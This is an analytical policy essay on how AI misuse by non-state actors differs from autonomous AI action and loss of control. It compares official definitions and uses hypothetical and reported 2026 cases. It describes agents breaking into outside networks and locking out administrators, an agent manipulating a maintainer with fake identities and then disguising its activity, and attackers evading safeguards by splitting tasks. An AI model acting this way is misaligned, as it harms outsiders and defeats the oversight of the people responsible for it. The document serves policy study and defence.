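# Malicious non-state actors and autonomous AI systems: how policy separates and weighs the two threats

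## Two ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in at least two ways. A person or group outside any government could use an AI system to cause damage they could not otherwise cause, or an AI system could take harmful actions that nobody told it to take. Researchers and officials usually call the first "misuse" or "malicious use" and the second "autonomous action". They reserve "loss of control" for situations in which regaining control of such a system is very difficult or impossible. Efforts to address the two dangers compete for the same public money, specialists, and space in laws and company policies.

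### One outage, two causes

Two hypothetical cases show how the dangers differ. In the ransom case, a criminal gang uses an AI agent, an AI model connected to tools such as a web browser and a command line, to attack a hospital group's network. Over a weekend, the agent finds a server with an old security flaw, copies passwords and encrypts the patient records. On Monday, the wards work from paper, surgeons postpone operations and ambulances take patients to other towns.

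In the route-planning case, a delivery company gives the same kind of agent the harmless job of finishing a large calculation of driving routes by Monday morning. The company's computers are too slow to meet the deadline. The agent finds a password in an old configuration file, uses it to enter a supplier's system, and from there reaches the hospital group's servers, which have spare capacity. It changes the administrators' passwords so that nobody can interrupt the calculation, and shuts down the programs that compete with it, including the patient records system, so the wards have to work from paper on Monday.

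Patients could not tell the two cases apart, but an investigator could, and would probably start by looking for someone who wanted the hospitals to fail. The ransom case involves such a person. In the route-planning case, the manager wanted a timetable and the developer wanted a product that sells, so no human intended the failure, whether or not the agent itself can be said to have intended anything.

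This matters for deterrence. The threat of prison keeps some people out of gangs, and police can follow the ransom payment, seize equipment or persuade an accomplice to cooperate. None of this works on the agent. A court might hold the delivery company or the developer liable, and the prospect of damages gives both a reason to take care. But neither intended the harm, and they will act to prevent it only if they foresee the danger.

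The outage could also have been prevented at different points in the two cases. Before the ransom attack, the company that sells access to the model could have refused the request, noticed what the account was doing or checked who the customer was. The route-planning attack involved no harmful request or suspicious customer, but the developer might have found in testing that the model gets round obstacles by means its users would never accept. The delivery company might have confined the agent to its own machines, required a person's approval for every new login, or read the activity log on Saturday. A repaired server and an offline backup would help protect the hospitals against either attack.

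A weekend without patient records is a serious incident but far from a catastrophe. The route-planning case is not a loss of control either, since the hospital's engineers can shut the system down. The policy debate is about the same two structures at a much larger scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper that treats AI as a matter of national security, describes terrorists who engineer bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and separately AI systems that escape human control. Until recently only the ransom case had close real counterparts, but in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations without being instructed to.

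### The basic terms

Both cases involve general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, defines an AI agent by its ability to carry out complex tasks with tools and "with little to no human oversight". Agents are useful because they need so little oversight, and this matters in both cases. The gang doesn't need skilled hackers to do the work, and the delivery company's staff are at home while the damage is happening.

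A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone can then download and run the result, called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such models with large research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources, and lists three drawbacks: developers cannot recall them, users can remove their protections more easily, and people can run them where no one is monitoring. A gang with a good enough open-weight model does not have to get past a vendor, which removes most of the chances to stop the ransom attack before it reaches the hospital. The delivery company has no motive to remove its model's protections, but if the model turns out to break into other people's servers, its developer cannot withdraw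 the copies already in use.

Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They have improved, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, which is why they favour several layers of protection over one. A filter that reads only the user's request would rightly let the route-planning job through, because the request itself is harmless. A monitor that watches the agent's actions might catch the intrusion in either case.

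A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find weaknesses in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. A result like this is relevant to both threats, because an agent that cannot break into a server cannot do so for a criminal group or on its own initiative. Such a result does not show how readily the agent would break in without being asked, which is a matter of propensity and needs separate tests. Both kinds of result call for some caution, because performance before release does not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

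Developers use a threat model to decide what to test. It describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps and with what means. For the ransom case, it would describe the human attackers, their money and skills, and the skill they lack that AI might supply. For the route-planning case, it would describe the agent's tools and permissions and the systems it can reach. A developer who considers only the gang will check thoroughly whether the model refuses to write an attack, but may never check what the model does with a password it finds.

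### Why states are a separate matter

The comparison mostly leaves out misuse by governments, and the term "non-state actor" marks that boundary. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines such an actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The definition applies only to that resolution, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it matches ordinary use, covering criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone attackers. The resolution obliges every state to deny these actors support, outlaw their attempts to make or acquire such weapons, and guard the relevant materials. This filled a gap in international law, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*. Terrorist groups do not sign treaties, so the law has to reach them through the governments on whose territory they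 operate.

States have more money, more specialists and better access to computing power than almost any private group, so AI adds less to what they could already do. They also have territory, infrastructure and a future to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on this contrast. Between great powers they propose deterrence, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Against terrorists they propose limiting capability by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and having AI companies detect malicious customers. In their words, deterrence "constrains the intent of superpowers", but no comparable threat works on a small group that is hard to find and may be willing to die.

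Deterrence does not work on an AI system that has escaped control, either. A threat can only influence the state or company in charge of the system before it escapes, and Hendrycks and colleagues include a rushed national project losing control of its AI among the outcomes rivals would want to prevent.

The line between state and non-state actors is less clear than the legal definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues include "small pariah states" among their rogue actors, so they classify actors first by how dangerous and deterrable they are, and only second by legal status. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that both criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" use general-purpose AI in their operations. The victim of an intrusion may not know for a long time which kind of attacker is responsible. Evidence about cyberattacks in particular often covers both state-associated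 and criminal attackers.

### Where the two worries come from

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than the fear that malicious actors might use them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond when control fails, traces the fear of losing control to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although the machines in the novel never take over. The mathematician Alan Turing knew the book. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, recounts that he argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control".

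In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained how people could lose control of a machine they had built. He disputed the common belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their command. He cited a checkers (draughts) program that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control of it.

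This is thin evidence, since a checkers program that surprises its author can only play checkers, and he can switch it off between moves. Wiener's accompanying argument has lasted better. He reasoned that to prevent a disaster, people need both the power to stop a machine and the knowledge that they should. A patient with ataxia has sound muscles but falls because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Operators of a machine that works much faster than they do are in a similar position, because they may not learn when to turn it off until the damage is done. Wiener also warned that a machine may obey instructions too literally, like the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. His more serious example was a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country really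 wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He therefore advised people to make certain, before starting a machine they cannot interrupt in time, that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. The route-planning case is a modern example of Wiener's argument, because the system took a deadline literally and nobody was monitoring it over the weekend.

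The statistician I. J. Good came to the problem of control as an enthusiast for intelligent machines. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Those activities include designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers have given that proviso far more attention than he did. Good's argument assumes machines that can do AI research at least as well as people.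 Wiener's assumes only speed and a badly chosen goal, so a reader who rejects the intelligence explosion can still take the route-planning case seriously.

Systematic study of AI in the hands of attackers began much later. In February 2017 a workshop in Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The resulting 26-author report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), found that nobody had yet analysed the combination of AI and malicious intent comprehensively. Its central argument was that AI could reduce the effort an attack takes. Attackers had long faced a trade-off between scale and quality. A fraudster, for example, could send a crude message to a million people or a carefully researched one to a few. If AI does the research and the writing, the careful message takes little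 effort too. More people can then carry out a given attack, they can do it more often, and targets that were never worth the effort become worth it. The report also predicted that AI-enabled attacks would be harder to attribute, which would weaken the threat of arrest that sets the ransom case apart.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only scenarios in which an individual or organisation uses AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. That covers governments as well as private attackers, and the report raises many concerns about surveillance and propaganda in authoritarian states. It excludes unintended harm, which it assigns to the neighbouring field of AI safety. This split did not reflect hostility between the fields. Dario Amodei, one of the report's 26 authors, was also the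 first-named author of a 2016 paper that the report cites as an example of AI safety research.

They also set aside algorithmic bias, mass unemployment and competitive races that erode safety standards, though they called the indirect threats "real, important, and urgent". Accidents, bias and job losses likewise fall outside the comparison between malicious non-state actors and autonomous AI systems. This division does not match the categories that official assessments use. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, placed loss of control under "malfunctions", next to unreliable output and bias, and put labour-market effects under "systemic risks". A biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice can do real harm, but neither involves an attacker or a system that takes significant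 steps of its own. Accidents are the hardest of these to exclude. If the route-planning agent had only crashed a hospital server with a badly formed message, that would have been an accident. The case counts as autonomous action because the agent used a password that nobody had given it, entered two networks unrelated to its task, and locked the administrators out.

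## How official and scientific definitions separate misuse from autonomous action

Researchers and officials have no common rule for telling misuse from autonomous action. Some look for bad intent and others for an instruction, and one scheme sorts risks by who or what acts, whether the result was expected and when it happens. All of these rules separate the ransom attack from the route-planning failure. They give different results when an outsider tricks an honest company's agent, or when a system does damage through error. These differences affect which events a government counts and which defences a developer builds.

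### Who has the bad intent

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguish four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. They focus on systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, who intentionally gets the AI system to cause harm that its developer did not want. Misalignment makes the system itself the adversary, because it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake has no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting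 any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Each area groups harms that similar measures could prevent. A developer can counter a hostile user by training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting access and guarding the model's weights. To counter a hostile AI system, the developer first tries to train it to pursue the intended goals, then limits what it can reach and monitors what it does, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. Shah and colleagues cover only these two areas in detail. They expect ordinary testing and cautious deployment to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and they think structural risks need norms and institutions that a single developer can't easily supply.

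Whether an action counts as misalignment depends largely on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers cases where the model has learned a bias as a kind of instinct, or where training has led it to believe a harmful action is good. The model need not hide anything. On this reading, the route-planning agent was misaligned if it had learned, in any form, that its developer would not want it inside a hospital's servers. If it had not, the intrusion looks more like a mistake, but Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to "a short sequence of outputs", and the agent worked its way through two networks over a weekend. A long, unwitting intrusion fits neither definition well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps, and that many real cases will combine more than one.

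Both definitions also judge harm against what the developer intended, which leaves a gap. A criminal group that trained its own model for attacks would be the developer, so its attacks would not go against the developer's intent. The older definition of malicious use by Brundage and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues call similar to their own, avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the developer's intent. The gap matters little as long as criminal groups rely on models that others have built, since Shah and colleagues count modifying a model for harmful ends as misuse.

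### Malicious use and malfunctions

Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* separate malicious use from malfunctions, the group that includes loss of control. Malfunctions all produce results that nobody wanted, so a government can use the category without first deciding whether an AI system can have intentions. But this makes the category very broad. It includes both a system that resists being switched off and a chatbot that invents a court case, though an engineer would approach them quite differently.

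The 2025 edition by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, the system undermines human control, for example by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow or because people have come to trust the systems. The route-planning agent's change of passwords is active behaviour on a small scale. If a hospital group let software assign beds and staff for ten years, until no employee remembered how to do it, that would be passive loss of control even if the software never broke a rule.

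Passive loss of control therefore falls outside autonomous action in the usual sense, even though it also involves no malicious human. Shah and colleagues include only "unintended, active loss of control" under misalignment, and would probably class the slow handover at the hospital as a structural risk.

Malicious intent and loss of control can also occur together. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues allow that a person might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case misuse would lead to loss of control. The reports define loss of control as a situation, regardless of its cause.

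### Entity, intention and timing

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), researchers associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected hundreds of risks from published lists and classified each by its cause. They recorded the entity responsible (a human or an AI system), the intention (whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and the timing (before or after the system's deployment). Each category has an "other" option for cases the original author left unclear.

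Because the questions are separate, the scheme can record combinations that tend to be lost in a single list of categories. The ransom attack has a human cause, is intentional and happens after deployment. The route-planning failure also counts as intentional and happens after deployment, but its cause is an AI system. The agent shut down the records program to free computing capacity, so the shutdown was an expected result of pursuing its goal. "Intentional" here doesn't imply malice, which makes the word easier to apply to a machine than "bad intent".

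The scheme is hard to apply to real events, because most have several causes. Some of the AI intrusions of 2026 began with a human error. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts that Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. One analyst might record a human cause and an unintentional outcome, while another might record an AI system that intentionally broke into a computer. Slattery and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying each risk as its original author had presented it, which works for a catalogue of published risks but does not help an investigator choose between causes.

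Timing matters because the Anthropic intrusions took place during evaluations, and a rule written only for products on the market would have missed them.

### Whether anyone gave the instruction

US agencies have written the most precise test so far, and it depends on instructions. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, published voluntary guidance jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in the summer before the guidance, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites.

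NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The definition applies to agents that companies already have, not only to machines far beyond human ability. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the order treats the new term as covering the same technologies.

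A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set. The limits can be policies, controls or security measures, and they must be meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

The limits may be explicit or implicit, which matters in the route-planning case because the delivery company never told its agent to stay out of hospital computers, and few managers would think to write such a rule. The agencies do not require harm, or even an effect on an outsider, so an agent that exceeds its task on its developer's own machines can cause a control incident. An incident can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it does not have to involve hacking. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents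 that move physical equipment without authority, contact outside parties or make unauthorised payments.

The definition also does not refer to what the agent knew or wanted. For the Anthropic intrusions, DeepMind's test would require investigators to establish whether models that had been told they were in a simulation knowingly went against their developer's intent. The agencies' test requires them to establish what the operator had told the models to do and whether anyone else had interfered, which they can often do from logs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article on the guidance, similarly argues that an incident record should keep observed behaviour separate from researchers' hypotheses about what an agent intended, and that an agent's fluent account of its own conduct is no substitute for network records.

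Misalignment can still help explain an incident. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models took actions against real people outside the tests. AISI (2026) strengthened the security of its test environment and separately investigated how failures of alignment had contributed. It defines alignment as "whether an AI model reliably acts as intended", including whether the model respects the limits it has been given. With this approach, investigators can agree that a control incident has happened before they agree on its cause.

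#### Hijacked agents count as instructed

NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's actions as instructed when they result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats them as part of its job. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular signal triggers behaviour that someone has hidden in it.

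Suppose a gang plants an order in the delivery company's inbox, and the company's agent reads it and encrypts the hospital's records. Neither the operator nor the developer wanted this, but an adversary directed it, so the agencies' definition excludes it. Because the definition uses the word "intentionally", a hidden harmful behaviour that a model acquired by accident in training could still lead to a control incident, since nobody directed it. The phrase "primary cause" leaves some room for mixed cases, in which an agent follows a planted order and then does something further on its own. These cases need separate treatment.

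A lawyer writing in the National Law Review reduces the test to whether "the agent itself departed from its mandate". That is a fair summary, but the test is harder to apply than it sounds. An investigator has to rule out an attacker before calling an action uninstructed, and a well-hidden prompt injection may take weeks to find. An event first classified as a control incident could be reclassified as an ordinary cyberattack once someone discovers the planted text.

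#### Source and target

The agencies also distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. US law already defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules or the law.

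One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. The route-planning failure would be a control incident for the delivery company to investigate and a cybersecurity incident for the hospital group. The ransom attack would be only a cybersecurity incident for the hospital group, because the gang's agent did what the gang told it to do. The difference might not matter much to the hospital's technicians on the Monday morning, but it would matter a great deal to whoever had to decide whether other agents of the same type were safe to run.

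Some of NIST's earlier work considered AI from the perspective of a human attacker or defender. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, described AI as a possible victim or target, and as a deceiver that could help an attacker write more convincing fraudulent messages or help a defender run a decoy. A person initiates the event in each of those roles, whereas the October definition describes problems that start with the AI system.

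#### Incidents, near-misses and hazards

The agencies use "control near-miss" for an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. This is easy to confuse with the everyday meaning of a near-miss, a dangerous event in which nobody gets hurt. Eurasia Review uses the AISI tests to show why near-misses matter. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but investigators found no resulting harm. Under the agencies' definition, these were probably full control incidents, because the agents had already gone beyond their task. Discovering that the agents could reach the internet, before any of them had done so, would be closer to a near-miss.

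The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an "incident" as an event that causes actual harm and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to it, according to the same article. The AISI episode would therefore be a hazard for the OECD and an incident for the US agencies. Anyone comparing counts from different bodies first needs to check which definitions they use, because control incidents can rise without any rise in harm.

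### Objections to the agencies' definition

In the TechRadar article, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition excludes hijacked and backdoored agents, and that the document addresses the companies that train and test agents rather than the organisations those agents break into. By his count, four leading developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, and the true number is probably above 80. About half of the disclosed cases reached an outside party, and none of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

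Excluding hijacked agents seems defensible. It follows from defining the category by the agent's instructions, and existing rules on cybersecurity incidents already cover prompt injection attacks. Including these attacks would mix cases that have a criminal to catch with cases that don't. But an agent that obeys any order it reads and an agent that exceeds its task may both do damage because they have too many passwords, so a company that studies only one kind of event could miss the shared weakness.

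The complaint about victims is stronger, although it applies more to the intended readers than to the definition, which expressly covers agents in use and effects on outsiders. NIST, NSA and CISA say that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, but the main audience is much narrower. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, particularly had in mind highly capable agents that are not yet on the market and run with reduced safeguards. Tens of thousands of businesses use agents, but, as the TechRadar author notes, only a handful of companies build the most advanced ones. The gap is real, although he has an interest in pointing it out because he works for a firm that sells security services.

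The definition is also unclear about which actions count as "significant", since it sets no threshold and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. Another difficulty is that it mentions only the operator and adversaries as possible sources of an instruction. An agent might switch off a security check because a well-meaning stranger on a programming forum recommends it. Because the stranger is neither operator nor adversary, the action would be uninstructed under a literal reading, even though the agent was following advice.

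NIST does not always separate misuse from autonomous action in the same way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions together. Grouping them suits a response team, which has to contain the damage before it knows the cause. The separate document on control incidents is for developers, who need to know whether their own system was the cause.

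The definition is voluntary, but according to the National Law Review commentary, it will probably shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits, whatever statutes eventually require.

### How much control is lost

None of these tests depends on how serious an incident is. A control incident could be an unauthorised email or the escape of a system that nobody can stop, and "loss of control" covers almost as wide a range. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) apply the term to situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under that definition, an outage that engineers end within an hour could qualify if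 it might have become a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* would exclude the same outage because control was easy to regain.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has proposed a scale that grades events by severity and duration (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025, *The Loss of Control Playbook*). The mildest degree is a deviation, where a system departs from what people wanted but the harm is limited and people can correct it. In a bounded loss of control, the harm is serious but people can still contain the situation. In a strict loss of control, the harm is extreme and permanent, and people cannot contain the situation.

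The weekend outage at the hospitals would be a deviation. It would be a bounded loss of control if the agent had copied itself into hospital networks across the country and engineers had needed months to remove it. A strict loss of control would require a system that no government or company could ever stop. Newspapers might call all three "loss of control", but evidence about one does not transfer easily to another. For example, a hundred deviations would show that agents exceed their instructions, but not that any agent could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

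Stix and colleagues name misalignment and malfunction, not human motives, as the triggers for a bounded or strict loss of control. An attack that a gang directs from start to finish therefore falls outside the scale, however many people it harms.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the tests to four simple cases. Two are the familiar ransom attack and route-planning failure. In the planted-order case, a gang hides an instruction in an email, and the delivery company's agent follows it and encrypts the hospital's records. In the crashed-server case, the agent has permission to send delivery times to the hospital but sends a badly formed message that crashes the records server.

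| Test | Ransom attack | Route-planning failure | Planted order | Crashed server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: who has bad intent? | Misuse | Misalignment, if the agent "knew" in their broad sense | Misuse, if the gang counts as a user | Mistake |
| Safety Reports: malicious use or malfunction? | Malicious use | Malfunction, but no loss of control | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| Slattery and colleagues: entity, intention, timing | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
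| NIST, NSA and CISA: a control incident? | No, the operator instructed it | Yes | No, an adversary instructed it | Probably not, the message was part of the task |
| Stix and colleagues: what degree of lost control? | None, the gang is in control | Deviation | None, the gang directs the agent | Deviation at most |

The tests agree completely only on the ransom attack. They also agree that the route-planning failure is not misuse, but they require different evidence. Shah and colleagues' test requires some account of what the agent knew, Slattery and colleagues' test requires evidence of whether the result was expected, and the agencies' test requires proof that nobody ordered the intrusion. An investigator with complete logs but no insight into the model's reasoning could apply the agencies' test but would struggle to apply Shah and colleagues' test.

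The planted order is harder to classify than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues define misuse by what a user does, but the user here is an honest delivery company, and the person with bad intent is an outsider who never had an account. Most readers would still call this misuse, and the agencies' reasoning supports that label. The defences differ from those against the ransom gang, though, because checking the customer's identity would not stop the outsider.

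The disagreement over the crashed server would affect official figures. A government that counted malfunctions would include the crash in the same total as the route-planning failure, while one that counted control incidents would probably record only the agent that broke into the hospital.

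## Cases that mix human intent and machine initiative

Many possible cases fall between the ransom attack, which a gang wanted and ordered, and the route-planning failure, which nobody wanted or requested. A person might choose the target and leave nearly every step to an agent, or an agent might involve people who don't know what they are helping with. To classify such a case, an investigator has to find out who intended the harm, who could have prevented it and who gave the instruction, and these may be three different parties.

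### People choose the targets and agents do most of the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

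A human operator began by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

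That percentage measures how the work was divided. The operators kept authority over the operation. They intended the espionage, chose the victims and approved each escalation, so this was misuse even though they did little of the work. The agent chose many of the individual steps, but all of them served an operation that people had ordered, so they would not count as uninstructed under the US agencies' definition.

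The operators hid the nature of the operation from Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their software divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the group only after sustained activity, and might have stopped the campaign sooner if it had recognised the pattern across those tasks. The victims also had some chance of stopping it, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools.

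A state-backed group is not a non-state actor, but a gang could divide the work in the same way. Anthropic argues that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to mount attacks like this. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) cites a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. GTG-1002 is weak evidence about amateurs because the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated. It also needed people who could check the agent's work, since Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

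### A person releases an agent and cannot call it back

Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model and connects it to a command line and a cryptocurrency wallet. He tells it to disable as many hospitals as it can and to keep copies of itself running, and then he destroys his own computer. Most definitions would class this as misuse because he intended the harm and gave the instruction. But if the agent were capable enough to survive, the situation a week later would look much like one in which an agent had escaped on its own. The agent would be attacking hospitals he had never heard of, and arresting him would do nothing to stop the attacks.

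*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Either kind could follow a deliberate release. The threat of prison might have stopped the man beforehand, but once the agent is running, the cloud companies that host its copies and the hospitals that defend their own networks are the ones that can still limit the damage.

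An open-ended goal makes responsibility harder to assign. The man might instead want nobody hurt but tell the agent to earn as much money as possible and let nobody interrupt it. If the agent then took over a hospital's servers for their computing power and locked out the administrators, it would be unclear whether he had instructed it to do so, because he told it to resist interruption but never mentioned hospitals. If an operator deliberately sets no limits, the agent has none to compromise, so a literal reading of the US agencies' definition could exclude some of the most reckless releases.

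### A criminal's agent exceeds the plan

A gang may also lose control of its own operation. For example, it might order an agent to encrypt one hospital group's billing records, and the agent might then spread through a shared supplier and shut down the region's ambulance dispatch system. A gang that wants a ransom has a selfish reason to avoid this outcome, because deaths would bring a much larger police investigation and perhaps no payment.

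Chocron and colleagues observe that agents on long tasks may derive intermediate goals "their operators never specified". They discuss this under unintentional harm, a category they reserve for agents with benign operators. Their category of intentional harm covers malicious operators who use an agent to cause damage. The ambulance outage fits neither category well, because the operator is malicious but did not want this harm. It could even count as a control incident under the US agencies' definition, because the agent ignored the limits set by its operator, the gang, though a gang is unlikely to report such an incident.

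This also makes such cases difficult to study. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies theories from criminology to 18 incidents involving AI agents, but it excludes human-directed misuse, and so would leave out a criminal's agent that went too far. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude models told to hack practice targets attacked real organisations instead. One model stopped when it recognised a real company, but another recognised one and took its access to the company's systems as permission. An agent working for a criminal gang might misjudge its limits in the same way.

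Approval points like those GTG-1002 used would have limited this kind of overreach. A gang that removes them to work faster loses the chance to notice that its agent has gone beyond the intended target. A vendor that refuses the gang's original request would prevent both the crime the gang planned and the one its agent added.

### An agent enlists people

The AISI tests of July 2026 included a small case of an agent trying to manipulate a person into helping it. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that the agent, while working on a cybersecurity task, researched the maintainers of a public software project, who decide which changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

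No person intended or ordered this deception. AISI concluded that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set", and AISI had not specifically told it to avoid social engineering. The episode is therefore evidence that an agent will manipulate a stranger to complete an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a system would recruit people for a lasting goal of its own.

The appropriate response depends partly on what the helper knows. A maintainer who falls for a fake identity intends no harm, and a warning might be enough to stop him. Someone who accepts money to run an unknown program without asking questions is at least careless. A person who understands the plan and joins it anyway is a malicious actor, and the threat of arrest might deter him. Human helpers can also refuse or go to the police, so an AI system that depends on them faces some of the same risks as human conspirators.

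An AI system's appeal to a human can be benign. Lemieux and Abouzeid also describe a constructed scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not raise a safety concern itself and gave an employee the evidence to do so. They class that intervention as transparent, whereas AISI's agent relied on the maintainer not knowing who was writing to him.

### A careless company harms outsiders

A private company is also a non-state actor, but it need not be malicious. Chocron and colleagues describe a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well and escalates until it is harassing people. They also describe a badly configured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another firm's servers. In both cases the company gave a legitimate instruction and wanted an ordinary commercial result. It could also have prevented the harm more easily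 than anyone else, by limiting the number of messages or requests.

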